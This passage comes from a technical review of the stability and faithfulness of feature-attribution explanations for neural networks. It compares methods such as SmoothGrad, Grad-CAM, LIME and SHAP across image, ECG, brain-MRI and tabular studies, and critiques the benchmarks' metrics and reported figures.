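| Relative output stability | 25% | Change in the logits: 0.5 | 0.5 |

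Percentage changes also have a weakness, because a score that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as much as one that rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Most pixels in an image have scores near zero, so the pixels that matter least could dominate the result. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures only on tabular data about borrowers, defendants and earners. They made 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 cases from each dataset. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad did best on the measures that divide by activations or logits, by an average of 12.7%.

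All five measures record the worst change the analyst finds, so they also depend on how long the analyst searches. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per case for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. LIME was still especially unstable on images of handwritten digits, and a longer search would probably have made it look worse.

### When the model is to blame

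The main difficulty with all these tests is that an explanation may change because of the model rather than the attribution method. If a small change in the input makes the model rely on different features, a faithful explanation must change too.

A small change to the input can change a network's internal activations even when the predicted class stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate two rings of points and then moved some points slightly. All the moved points kept their predicted class, but the activations for some of them now resembled those of the other class. Dividing the change in the explanation by the change in activations accounts for this, whereas dividing it by the change in the input does not.

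In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) show how much an explanation's robustness can depend on the model. They computed plain gradients for 1,735 photographs before and after adding noise, using both ordinary image classifiers and versions trained to withstand small malicious changes to the input. The rank correlation between the gradient maps before and after the noise was about 36 times as high for the specially trained networks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03. The attribution method was the same, so the difference came from the models. The specially trained networks were also less accurate. One network's accuracy was 56% with the special training and 76% without it.

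Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. Someone using the model to learn about a disease needs the stable patterns, and might reasonably want an explanation to be even more stable than the model. A clinician deciding whether to trust one output is closer to the debugger, because the clinician needs to know what the model used for this patient.

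Comparing methods on a single model partly solves the problem, but a method that correctly follows changes in the model's behavior will still look worse than one that does not. Researchers have tried to prevent this by restricting which pairs of inputs they compare.

### Keeping only unchanged predictions

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compares two explanations only if the model's top class is the same for both inputs. Agarwal and colleagues had already built this condition into their measures. The newer benchmark also counts how many pairs meet it, and it uses changes that cameras and software make: a rotation of 15 degrees, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. It covers four attribution methods, four image networks and three collections of photographs (ImageNet, COCO and CIFAR-10).

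Each pair of maps gets three component scores:

- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two maps within small windows of 11 by 11 pixels.
- Rank correlation measures whether the two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. The benchmark rescales Spearman's correlation ρ to (ρ + 1)/2, so two unrelated maps score about 0.5.
- Top-100 overlap is the number of entries in both maps' top 100, divided by the number in either. Each map has 150,528 entries, one for each pixel and colour channel.

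The overall score is the plain average of the three. The results on ImageNet were:

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The rescaling makes some of these results look better than they are. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21. An overlap of 0.060 means that about 11 of the top 100 entries stayed in the top 100, compared with about 48 for Grad-CAM.

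The four methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute Grad-CAM's lead to its coarse grid. The grid here has only 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so small disturbances average out.

The benchmark also favours coarse maps in a less reasonable way. Its formulas compare the two maps position by position, without rotating or shifting the second map back. If a photographed dog moves 20 pixels to the right and the explanation correctly moves with it, a finely detailed map no longer lines up with the original and scores lower. Grad-CAM's score drops less because its cells are more than 20 pixels wide. This may largely explain the finding that rotation disturbs explanations more than noise does.

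Some of the changes left very few pairs to compare. On average, the predicted class stayed the same for 34.5% of images after noise and 30.9% after rotation, but for only 1.0% after JPEG compression, 0.8% after brightening and 0.1% after the sideways shift. The model was probably unusually sure of the few images that kept their class after the shift, so the stability of their explanations is little evidence of how stable explanations are for the other 99.9%.

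Several of the published figures also contradict each other:

- Average retention on ImageNet is 63.3%. But the highest retention for any network and collection was 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for the shift, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for JPEG compression. Even if ImageNet had all five of these maximums, its average would be 40.8%.
- The smallest group of surviving pairs supposedly contains 553. Yet the shift never left more than 0.6% of the images, which is about 240 of the 40,000 from ImageNet, the largest collection.
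- Grad-CAM's average on ImageNet is 0.722, but its lowest score on any of the four networks is 0.790. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.
- On COCO, Integrated Gradients scored 0.546 on one network and supposedly varied by at most 0.09 between networks. That puts every network at 0.456 or above, but the average is 0.444.

The ImageNet retention figure would make sense if it excluded some of the five changes, but the paper doesn't say that it does. The last contradiction matters because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use the 0.09 figure to argue that the choice of attribution method affects stability more than the choice of network.

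The set-up for COCO is also odd, because each network received a new final layer for 80 classes, apparently without any training, so its "predicted class" meant very little. On CIFAR-10, the networks kept their ImageNet classes and classified enlarged thumbnails into them. These set-ups would explain why so few predictions survived on both datasets, and they weaken any conclusion about explanations of those predictions.

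The ranking is more credible than the scores. Grad-CAM came first in all 12 combinations of network and collection, usually by a wide margin, though other tests of it give conflicting results. It is reasonable to conclude that Grad-CAM's coarse maps change less than pixel-level maps, but not to rely on a score of 0.722.

### Requiring similar output scores

Requiring only that the top class stay the same is a loose condition. A model's probability for pneumonia could fall from 0.95 to 0.55 and the pair of inputs would still pass, although the model has clearly responded to the change.

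Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, also limit how far the output may move. For them, x′ is similar to x only if

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the logit of the predicted class and ρ is here a limit on distance, not a correlation. Their measure, output-similarity robustness, is the average of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ over such inputs, and lower is better.

Adding random noise is a poor way to find these inputs. In one of their examples, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. They instead train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They train a separate generator for each image on about 1,500 copies of it, which takes around three minutes for a chest X-ray.

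To check whether their measure depends on the model, they trained two networks on each of three image datasets, one fully and the other for only one or two passes through the data. On the chest X-rays, the accuracies were 94.5% and 76.5%, respectively. They then ranked the attribution methods with their own measure and with an older sensitivity measure, which is the largest change in the explanation across nearby training images with the same predicted class.

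The sensitivity rankings changed with how well the network was trained. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients ranked last for the well-trained network but fourth for the badly trained one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient, fell from third to last. With output-similarity robustness, the ranking was the same for both networks on every dataset. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that their measure reflects the attribution method rather than the model.

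That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The paper sets δ high, at 5.0 in its examples, to include as many images as possible that keep the predicted class. In a two-class model, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's logit can take its probability from 0.999 to 0.87, so in practice the condition is not much stricter than requiring the class to stay the same. As printed, the training formula even penalises the generator when the logit has fallen by less than δ and stops penalising it once the fall reaches δ, which pushes the outputs apart.

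The order could also have stayed constant partly because the measure uses raw distances. A method whose scores are always large would come last on every network, however stable its maps looked. This can't be the whole explanation, because the sensitivity measure also uses raw distances and its rankings did change. A constant order also isn't obviously desirable, since some methods may really be more stable on one network than on another, just as DeepSHAP was more faithful on some networks than on others.

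### Medical images and the choice of similarity measure

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They used eight networks and ten attribution methods (eight methods for convolutional networks and two for transformers).

The experiments disturbed the images in two ways. The adversarial test searched for a change of at most 2/255 per pixel that would lower the scores of the features the original explanation ranked highest, and kept only changes that left the predicted class unchanged. It used 100 images per method. The natural test reduced the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle noise to all the test images.

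They compared maps by SSIM, plain distance and a new measure of regional agreement. The last averages each map over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, treats the result as a probability distribution and calculates how similar the two maps' distributions are. Higher is better for SSIM and agreement, and lower is better for distance. These are the results for one network, ResNet-50, on the skin photographs. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

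| Disturbance | Regional agreement (Grad-CAM++ / SmoothGrad) | SSIM (Grad-CAM++ / SmoothGrad) | Distance (Grad-CAM++ / SmoothGrad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.62 | 50.05 / 9.49 |
| Lower contrast | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.62 | 9.28 / 9.54 |
| JPEG compression | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 25.88 / 9.59 |
| Speckle noise | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 25.33 / 9.60 |

Against an attacker, SmoothGrad scores best on all three measures. Against natural disturbances, Grad-CAM++ scores best on agreement and SSIM, but SmoothGrad usually scores best on distance. This is probably because Grad-CAM++ marks broad regions with high scores, so the effect of a small shift adds up over many pixels. The ranking of the two methods for transformers also depended on the measure. A hospital would have to decide what kind of disturbance it expects, and whether it cares about regions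 or exact pixels, before asking which method is most stable.

Repetto and colleagues report no filter for unchanged predictions in their tests with natural disturbances, so the results have the problem that the Feature Attribution Stability Suite tries to avoid. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% to 77% under JPEG compression, so at least 14% of its predictions must have changed, and some of the changes in the explanations come from the model rather than the attribution method. The suite's 1.0% retention under JPEG compression looks even stranger beside these results, because all eight medical networks were still right at least 72% of the time after compression.

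SmoothGrad's SSIM was 0.62 or 0.61 whether the disturbance was a targeted attack, lower contrast, compression or speckle. Such constant scores are suspicious because SmoothGrad adds random noise, so its maps would differ between runs even on an unchanged image. An SSIM of about 0.6 may reflect only that variation. Running SmoothGrad twice on each undisturbed image would have settled this, but the study reports no such control.

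The new agreement measure partly addresses an objection that Kamath and colleagues raise to top-k overlap, the share of the k most important pixels that two maps have in common. Top-k overlap counts only exact matches. If the highlighting moves by one pixel but stays on the same petal of a flower, the overlap can drop sharply although a person would see no difference. Random noise can therefore look as damaging as a deliberate attack when measured by top-k overlap.

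Their remedy is to count a top pixel as a match if it lies within one or two pixels of a top pixel in the other map. For Integrated Gradients on one attacked flower photograph, the top 1,000 pixels overlapped by 14%. A one-pixel tolerance raised the overlap to 25% or 37%, depending on which map the tolerance was applied to, and a two-pixel tolerance raised it to 40% or 62%. On images of handwritten digits, a one-pixel tolerance raised the average overlap from about 40% to over 90%.

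The results on digit images are weaker evidence than they seem. Each image has only 784 pixels, and Kamath and colleagues used the top 100. The 3-by-3 blocks around 100 well-spread pixels could cover the whole image, in which case every pixel would match. Chance matches are less of a concern in the flower photographs, which are much larger, and the objection to requiring exact matches clearly has some merit. The Feature Attribution Stability Suite counts only exact matches, so its low top-100 overlaps may exaggerate how much the explanations changed.

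Whether a small shift in attribution from one pixel to another is harmless still depends on the image. The shift doesn't matter if both pixels lie inside the same tumour, but it may matter if they lie on opposite sides of its edge. The idea of a small shift doesn't apply to a loan application, because the distance between income and age on the form doesn't reflect how similar they are.

### Running the method again

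In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases without changing the input. The cases came from four tabular datasets (diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customer churn). The methods were LIME, SHAP, DiCE (which looks for small changes to a case that would flip the decision) and a random baseline.

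Each feature gets a distribution of 50 scores. Conti and colleagues measure how far apart two features' distributions are, from 0 if they coincide to 1 if they don't overlap. They call an explanation k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least 0.9 apart. If income's score is between 0.50 and 0.54 on every run and debt's is between 0.30 and 0.34, income reliably ranks above debt.

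This definition doesn't check whether the top features are well separated from the ones below them. Suppose age scores between 0.29 and 0.33. The explanation is still 2-stable because income and debt are well apart, but age may overtake debt on the next run. An applicant who is told the "top two reasons" could then get a different second reason. Conti and colleagues also describe a check that compares the top group with all the remaining features. That check would detect this problem and is better for a short list of reasons.

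SHAP was usually more stable than LIME. With a random forest model, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in every case on the churn and diabetes datasets, in 96% of cases on mobile phones and in 74% on heart disease. On churn and diabetes, SHAP drew enough samples to give practically the same scores every time.

These results don't carry over to deep learning. The models were random forests, decision trees, support vector machines and logistic regressions, and tables like these have far fewer features than an ECG.

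Bansal and colleagues tested how explanations of deep networks change when an analyst changes a method's random seed or one of its settings. Changing only the seed was enough to change LIME's maps. But changing the number of image patches that LIME uses caused about 130 times as much variation in one accuracy score as changing the seed did. That score measures how quickly the predicted probability rises as the most important pixels are added back to a blank image.

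Even a minor setting can affect the accuracy of an explanation. One attribution method slides a grey square over the image and records how the prediction changes. When Bansal and colleagues made the square one pixel larger or smaller, the attribution maps looked almost identical, but their accuracy at locating the main object varied by about 10%.

Averages over a dataset hide most of this variation, because a new seed improves the explanation for some images and worsens it for others. A developer who reruns LIME on a whole test set might get the same average twice and conclude that the seed doesn't matter, even though individual patients get different explanations. Fixing the seed would make the maps repeatable but would only hide the variation.

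Studies should at least report their settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind a study's explanations, including the baseline and the way a method generates its altered inputs.

### Stable explanations can be wrong

This literature contains examples similar to the procedure that always marks the R-peak. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes has a maximum sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. Conti and colleagues note that a completely unfaithful method can reach the highest k-stability if it repeats the same distinct scores every time.

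Real methods are less extreme, and it is less clear whether their stability comes at the expense of faithfulness. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input limits how fast its explanation can change, which makes it the obvious test case. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust of the methods they tested but the least faithful, while Integrated Gradients was among the less robust and more faithful methods.

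Yeh and colleagues' test of faithfulness puts SmoothGrad at a disadvantage, however. They replaced random sets of pixels with a baseline value and checked whether the fall in the output matched the sum of those pixels' scores. Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so its scores estimate this effect. SmoothGrad's scores are slopes, and a pixel with a steep slope can already be at the baseline value, so replacing it changes nothing. Yeh and colleagues warn that the two kinds of scores should be compared separately. The mismatch doesn't fully explain SmoothGrad's result, though, because SmoothGrad also did worse than plain gradients, which are slopes too.

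Yeh and colleagues smoothed several kinds of explanation by averaging over nearby inputs, which in most cases made the explanations both more stable and more faithful. They measured faithfulness by how well the scores predict the change in output when the input changes substantially. Smoothing seems to help up to a point, since some of what it removes is noise, but unlimited smoothing would make every explanation the same.

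Bansal and colleagues found signs that too much smoothing can make an ordinary network's explanations resemble those of a more robust one. They compared SmoothGrad maps for an ordinary network with plain-gradient maps for a version trained to withstand malicious changes to the input. When SmoothGrad used more noisy copies of the input, the two sets of maps became up to 1.4 times as similar, although the networks work quite differently. A doctor looking at the smoother map might think the model making the diagnosis is more robust than it is.

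Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If two runs on the same patient and the same model rank different features first, at least one of the rankings must be wrong, whereas two runs that agree could both be wrong. Disagreement between slightly different inputs proves less, because both explanations can be right if the model relies on different features for each input.

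## Experiments that retrain the model

Rerunning an attribution method on the same network can only reveal noise in the method. Retraining the network also changes the model being explained, so the results are harder to interpret.

In the usual design, a developer trains the same network several times on the same data and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, the order of the training examples and any other random choices. An analyst then uses the same attribution method to explain each network's output for the same case, and computes the correlation between each pair of attribution maps (45 pairs for ten networks). The method's retraining stability is the average correlation over all pairs and cases. It is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones.

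Small design choices can change the result, such as whether the test cases stay the same across runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment on tabular data in which 37% of feature pairs had unstable rankings when both the random seed and the data split changed between runs. The figure fell to 23% when the training and test data were fixed, so more than a third of the apparent instability came from changing the data rather than the seed.

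The networks should also be about equally accurate and agree on the case, or some of the maps will explain different decisions. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model, kept only those whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and explained only texts that all of these copies labeled the same way. It also used a deterministic attribution method, so the method itself added no variation between runs.

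The choice of similarity measure matters too. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained a network that detects fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. They then trained a simple classifier to guess which of two networks a SHAP map came from, rather than computing correlations between maps. Their consistency score is 1 if the guesses are no better than chance and 0 if they are always right. It averaged 0.33, so the classifier was right about 83% of the time. The score measures how easily the maps can be told apart, not how alike they are. If one network's maps were always slightly brighter in one corner, a classifier could separate them perfectly even at a correlation of 0.99.

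Watson and colleagues blame the networks rather than the attribution methods for the inconsistency. As part of their evidence, they report that support vector machines scored 0.94 on a simpler task with handwritten digits. But training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so a new seed produces almost the same model to explain. They also found that standard measures of explanation quality correlated only weakly with consistency. They reason that if the explanations are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the networks, but a weak correlation doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful.

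### Retrained electrocardiogram models

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, ran a much larger experiment with correlations. They used 873,710 ECGs from a hospital in Utrecht, each reduced to one representative heartbeat in eight leads. They trained ten networks from different random starts for each of nine diagnoses, 90 in total, and compared 12 attribution methods.

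All the networks performed well, with an average AUROC above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with the diagnosis than to a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

The explanations varied much more between retrainings than the accuracy did. SmoothGrad had the highest average correlation between retrainings, at 0.82, Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, at 0.29, and most methods were between 0.41 and 0.65. (Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.) The overall average is given in one place as 0.52, but the averages for single diagnoses range from 0.54 to 0.62, which can't all be right if they are averages of the same correlations.

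Grad-CAM's correlations varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.39, even though it had the best input stability on photographs in the Feature Attribution Stability Suite.

The low correlations, which Arends and colleagues regard as a failing of the attribution methods, may instead arise because the networks learned to use different features. Right bundle branch block, for example, changes the trace in both leads V1 and V6, so one network could learn to rely on V1 and another on V6. If a faithful map for each network spread all its weight evenly over the lead that network used, the correlation between the two maps would be −0.14.

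A high correlation isn't proof of quality either, since the procedure that always marks the R-peak would get a perfect one.

### The weight-randomisation test

A simple test catches that procedure. A network with random weights has learned nothing about ischaemia, so its explanations should have little in common with those of the trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed checking this directly:

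1. Explain a case on the trained network.
2. Replace the learned weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer from the output towards the input.
3. Explain the same case again and compare the two maps.

On photographs, the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants barely changed under these checks. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

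Arends and colleagues ran the test layer by layer on one network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. For most methods, the correlation with the original maps fell to nearly zero. Saliency, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad lost correlation more slowly and kept some of it even when every weight was random, which erased everything the network had learned. One of these three methods also had the most stable maps across retrainings.

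A random network can produce a similar map because it still has the same architecture and receives the same input. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) points out that a network's architecture alone captures much low-level structure, particularly in images. In one earlier experiment, a classifier that used the features of an untrained network misclassified only 2% of handwritten digits.

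Ignoring signs probably also contributes. Saliency maps usually record the size of each gradient but not its sign. In a random network, positive and negative gradients are about equally likely, so signed maps tend to have no correlation with the original map. Unsigned values can't cancel, so unsigned maps still show the effect of anything in the input or the network's design that makes gradients large in general. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a similar result for Integrated Gradients, which failed the test with unsigned scores and passed with signed ones.

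Binder and colleagues argue against using the test to rank methods. A method that outputs fresh random noise every time passes perfectly, because unrelated noise maps are uncorrelated. Gradient maps are often noisy, so they tend to do well for the same bad reason. Methods that remove noise, such as SmoothGrad, make any remaining similarity between maps easier to detect.

Binder and colleagues also argue that an explanation should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass in a photograph, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should ignore the grass both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful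 explanation should not have changed completely either.

These arguments explain a slow decline in correlation better than they explain the correlation SmoothGrad still had at the end. By then the lower layers were random too, so no learned features remained to account for it. The remaining correlation suggests that part of a SmoothGrad map comes from the ECG and the network's design, though one network for one diagnosis is weak evidence of how large that part is.

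### The most stable method also passed the corruption test

SmoothGrad did best when Arends and colleagues corrupted the points each method highlighted, although one might expect it to do badly if it mostly traced the input. In each of 30 steps, they replaced the highest-scoring 1% of each ECG with values interpolated from the neighbouring points plus random noise. AUROC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad, which is equivalent to guessing. It fell to about 0.65 with Saliency, DeepSHAP and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the input value. Most other methods ended near 0.75. With Grad-CAM the AUROC was still 0.92, so corrupting nearly a third of the trace in the places it marked made little difference.

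This result is striking because Kiourti and colleagues had found the method to be the least faithful of those they tested on images. The kind of corruption may be part of the reason. Interpolating a point and adding noise changes its value only moderately, and a gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes. The test therefore suits methods based on slopes, just as replacing pixels with a fixed baseline suits Integrated Gradients. Scattered noise may also disrupt a network more than a single corrupted block does, which would put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage because its maps highlight broad regions. Comparing the effects of corrupting random scattered points and random blocks would show how much this contributes, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.92.

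The result also concerns accuracy over a whole test set. It doesn't show how often SmoothGrad fails on a single patient.

### Retraining stability and known anatomy

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, 2026) is far more favourable to retraining stability. The researchers used brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British research database, and ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. They applied eight attribution methods to several network designs on two tasks, then checked whether any of seven metrics for evaluating explanations could predict clinical relevance.

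They measured clinical relevance in three ways. Voxel-based morphometry compares scans point by point to find where brain tissue varies with a condition or trait. Regional volumes do the same for whole brain structures. For the third measure, radiologists assessed the explanations.

Many widely used metrics had a negligible correlation with the clinical evidence, and often reflected the network's architecture more than the quality of the explanation. Only retraining stability, which the study calls Robustness, did consistently well. It agreed with the evidence from morphometry, regional volumes and the radiologists, and the choice of architecture had little effect on it. The study also describes it as needing little computation, but that can only be true once the network has been trained several times.

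If each of the eight methods counts as a single data point, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and testing seven metrics makes it more likely that at least one will reach that threshold by chance. Success on all three measures makes chance a less likely explanation, but the measures overlap. Morphometry and regional volumes both describe where tissue has grown or shrunk, and radiologists know where to expect those changes.

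The larger problem is that all three measure plausibility, not faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for assessing explanations in medical imaging, recommends evaluating the two independently. An explanation can be stable even when they disagree. Watson and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token in the X-rays because it revealed the hospital, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. A map that faithfully highlighted the token would seem implausible to a radiologist, but it would probably be stable, since a retrained network would find the same shortcut.

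A faithfulness metric may therefore be valid even if it doesn't correlate with clinical evidence. When the network relies on something other than anatomy, a good metric should give high scores to explanations that show this.

### When a map highlights the wrong region

An attribution map may highlight an unexpected region of a brain scan because the attribution method is wrong or because the network uses that region. For example, if a network is trained to predict the volume of the hippocampus and the map highlights the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities nearby, the map could be wrong, or the network could be estimating the volume from the ventricles because the sizes of the two structures are related.

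Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used about 45,000 UK Biobank scans to create prediction tasks in which only one brain region held useful information. They measured single regions, statistically removed whatever each measurement shared with other parts of the brain, and trained networks to predict what was left. When they blanked out the region in question, the networks' predictive power fell to almost zero, which confirmed that the useful information was only in that region. A map that highlights other regions is therefore probably wrong, although a network can also react to regions that don't help it predict.

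On brain scans, SmoothGrad consistently located the right regions, while Grad-CAM often missed them. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network according to fixed rules, highlighted large areas irrelevant to the task. On ordinary photographs, SmoothGrad did worse than the other two, so a ranking from one type of image can't be assumed to hold for the other.

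This gives the brain-MRI finding some support. If SmoothGrad is as stable on brain scans as on ECGs, choosing a method by how stable its explanations are when the model is retrained would select one that is accurate on brain scans.

However, Siegel and colleagues suspect that LRP tends to highlight strong contrast, such as the border of the ventricles. Retraining the network does not change the scan, so this error should recur every time. The ventricles also grow with age and in Alzheimer's disease, so a method that merely outlined them would look stable and clinically relevant in a study of ageing or dementia, whatever the network relied on. None of the three clinical comparisons would detect this error.

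### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The brain-MRI study compares methods and finds that the more stable ones are also more plausible. Arends and colleagues are mostly concerned with the level of stability, and they consider a correlation of about 0.5 too low to trust a map in a hospital. Both can be true, and the ECG results even fit the idea that more stable methods are better, because SmoothGrad was the most stable method and led to the largest loss of accuracy.

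The real tension is within the ECG study, between SmoothGrad's success in the corruption test and its failure in the weight-randomisation test. A simple model shows why retraining stability can't resolve it. Suppose every map is the sum of four unrelated parts:

- Trace: what any network of this design would highlight in this input, trained or not.
- Shared: features that every retrained network has learned to use.
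- Own: features that only this particular network uses.
- Error: noise from the attribution method.

The correlation between two retrained networks' maps is then the proportion of the variance that comes from trace and shared features. The correlation between a trained network's maps and those of a fully randomised network is the proportion from trace alone, provided both sets of maps vary equally. A clinician wants the shared and own parts, which together reflect what this network learned. Here are four hypothetical methods.

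| Method | Trace | Shared | Own | Error | Correlation between retrainings | Correlation with random network | Learned part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

D and E score equally on retraining stability, although D mostly traces the input. F and G also score equally, although F is the most faithful of the four and more than half of G is noise. The weight-randomisation test detects D's flaw but can't distinguish F from G. Comparing maps with known anatomy may not favour F either, because textbooks are less likely to include features that only one network uses.

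SmoothGrad's 0.82 is consistent with either D or E, and some of it may also come from averaging away noise. If half of a plain gradient map's variance is shared signal and half is error, the correlation between retrainings is 0.50. Cutting the error variance to a fifth of its original value raises the correlation to 0.83 without changing the signal. That would be a real improvement unrelated to tracing the input.

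In real attribution maps, these parts can overlap. A map may highlight the tall part of a heartbeat for any network, and the trained network may also use that part. In that case, the trace is not an error.

### Experiments that could decide it

The most informative experiment would swap maps between two retrained networks. The experimenter would corrupt one patient's ECG according to the first network's map and measure how much that network's score drops. They would then repeat the test on the same network with the second network's map, and again with a map from a randomised network.

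If SmoothGrad's three maps all cause about the same drop, its stability comes from tracing the input, which is also an effective way to damage an ECG. If the maps from the two trained networks cause equally large drops and the random one causes a much smaller drop, the networks share features and SmoothGrad's 0.82 is justified. For Guided Grad-CAM, the useful comparison is between a network's own map and the other network's. If its own map causes a clearly larger drop, some of the low correlation of 0.29 reflects real differences between the networks. If both maps cause equally small drops, the method is probably noisy.

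If a network can detect right bundle branch block from either V1 or V6, a correct map could look no better than a swapped one, because the network can still use one lead when the other is corrupted. The test should therefore include levels of corruption high enough to remove both signs.

A developer could also create the difference deliberately, by training some networks on normal ECGs and others on ECGs with the P-wave, the small bump before each spike, blanked out. The developer would then compare the two groups' explanation maps for the same intact recordings. If the normally trained networks rely on the P-wave, and corrupting it lowers their scores but not those of the others, faithful maps for the two groups must differ there. High similarity would then count against the method, whereas a retraining study would count it in the method's favor. Siegel and colleagues' tasks allow the reverse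 check. In those tasks the useful information lies in one known region, which every accurate network must use, so a method whose maps shift to other regions after retraining is probably at fault.

These experiments require access to the training process, which a hospital that bought a finished model doesn't have. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends training several versions with different seeds to estimate how far to trust an explanation. This suits researchers who want to know which parts of the heartbeat matter for a disease, since a feature that appears in only one network out of ten is a poor candidate. It is less useful to a clinician with one network and one patient, because a map that highlights lead V1 can be correct for the network that made the diagnosis even if nine other networks would have used V6.

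## What can be proved about stable explanations

An attribution method that returns the same map for every patient is perfectly stable but useless, because the map contains no information specific to any patient. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls an explanation informative only if it narrows down how the model might behave, which an explanation that ignores the model can't do. Faithfulness alone isn't enough either, because a tautology can be perfectly faithful without being informative.

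A stable explanation is therefore useful only if it also has another merit, such as describing the model accurately or giving usable advice. Several theorems limit which merits can be combined with stability.

### A model that takes the larger of two numbers

Suppose a risk score is the larger of two warning signs, f = max(x₁, x₂). A patient's signs are 1.00 and 0.99 in one recording and 0.99 and 1.00 in another, so the risk is 1.00 both times. The table gives the scores that four attribution methods assign to each sign. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value use a baseline of zero, and SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

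| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in scores divided by change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| SmoothGrad | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 5.6 |
| Shapley value | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |

The input changes by 0.014 and the gradient by 1.41, a ratio of 100. If x₁ and x₂ differed by only 0.001, the ratio would be 1,000, and it grows without limit as the difference shrinks. Yet the gradient is exactly right at both points. In the first recording, x₁ alone determines the output, so a tiny change in x₂ has no effect.

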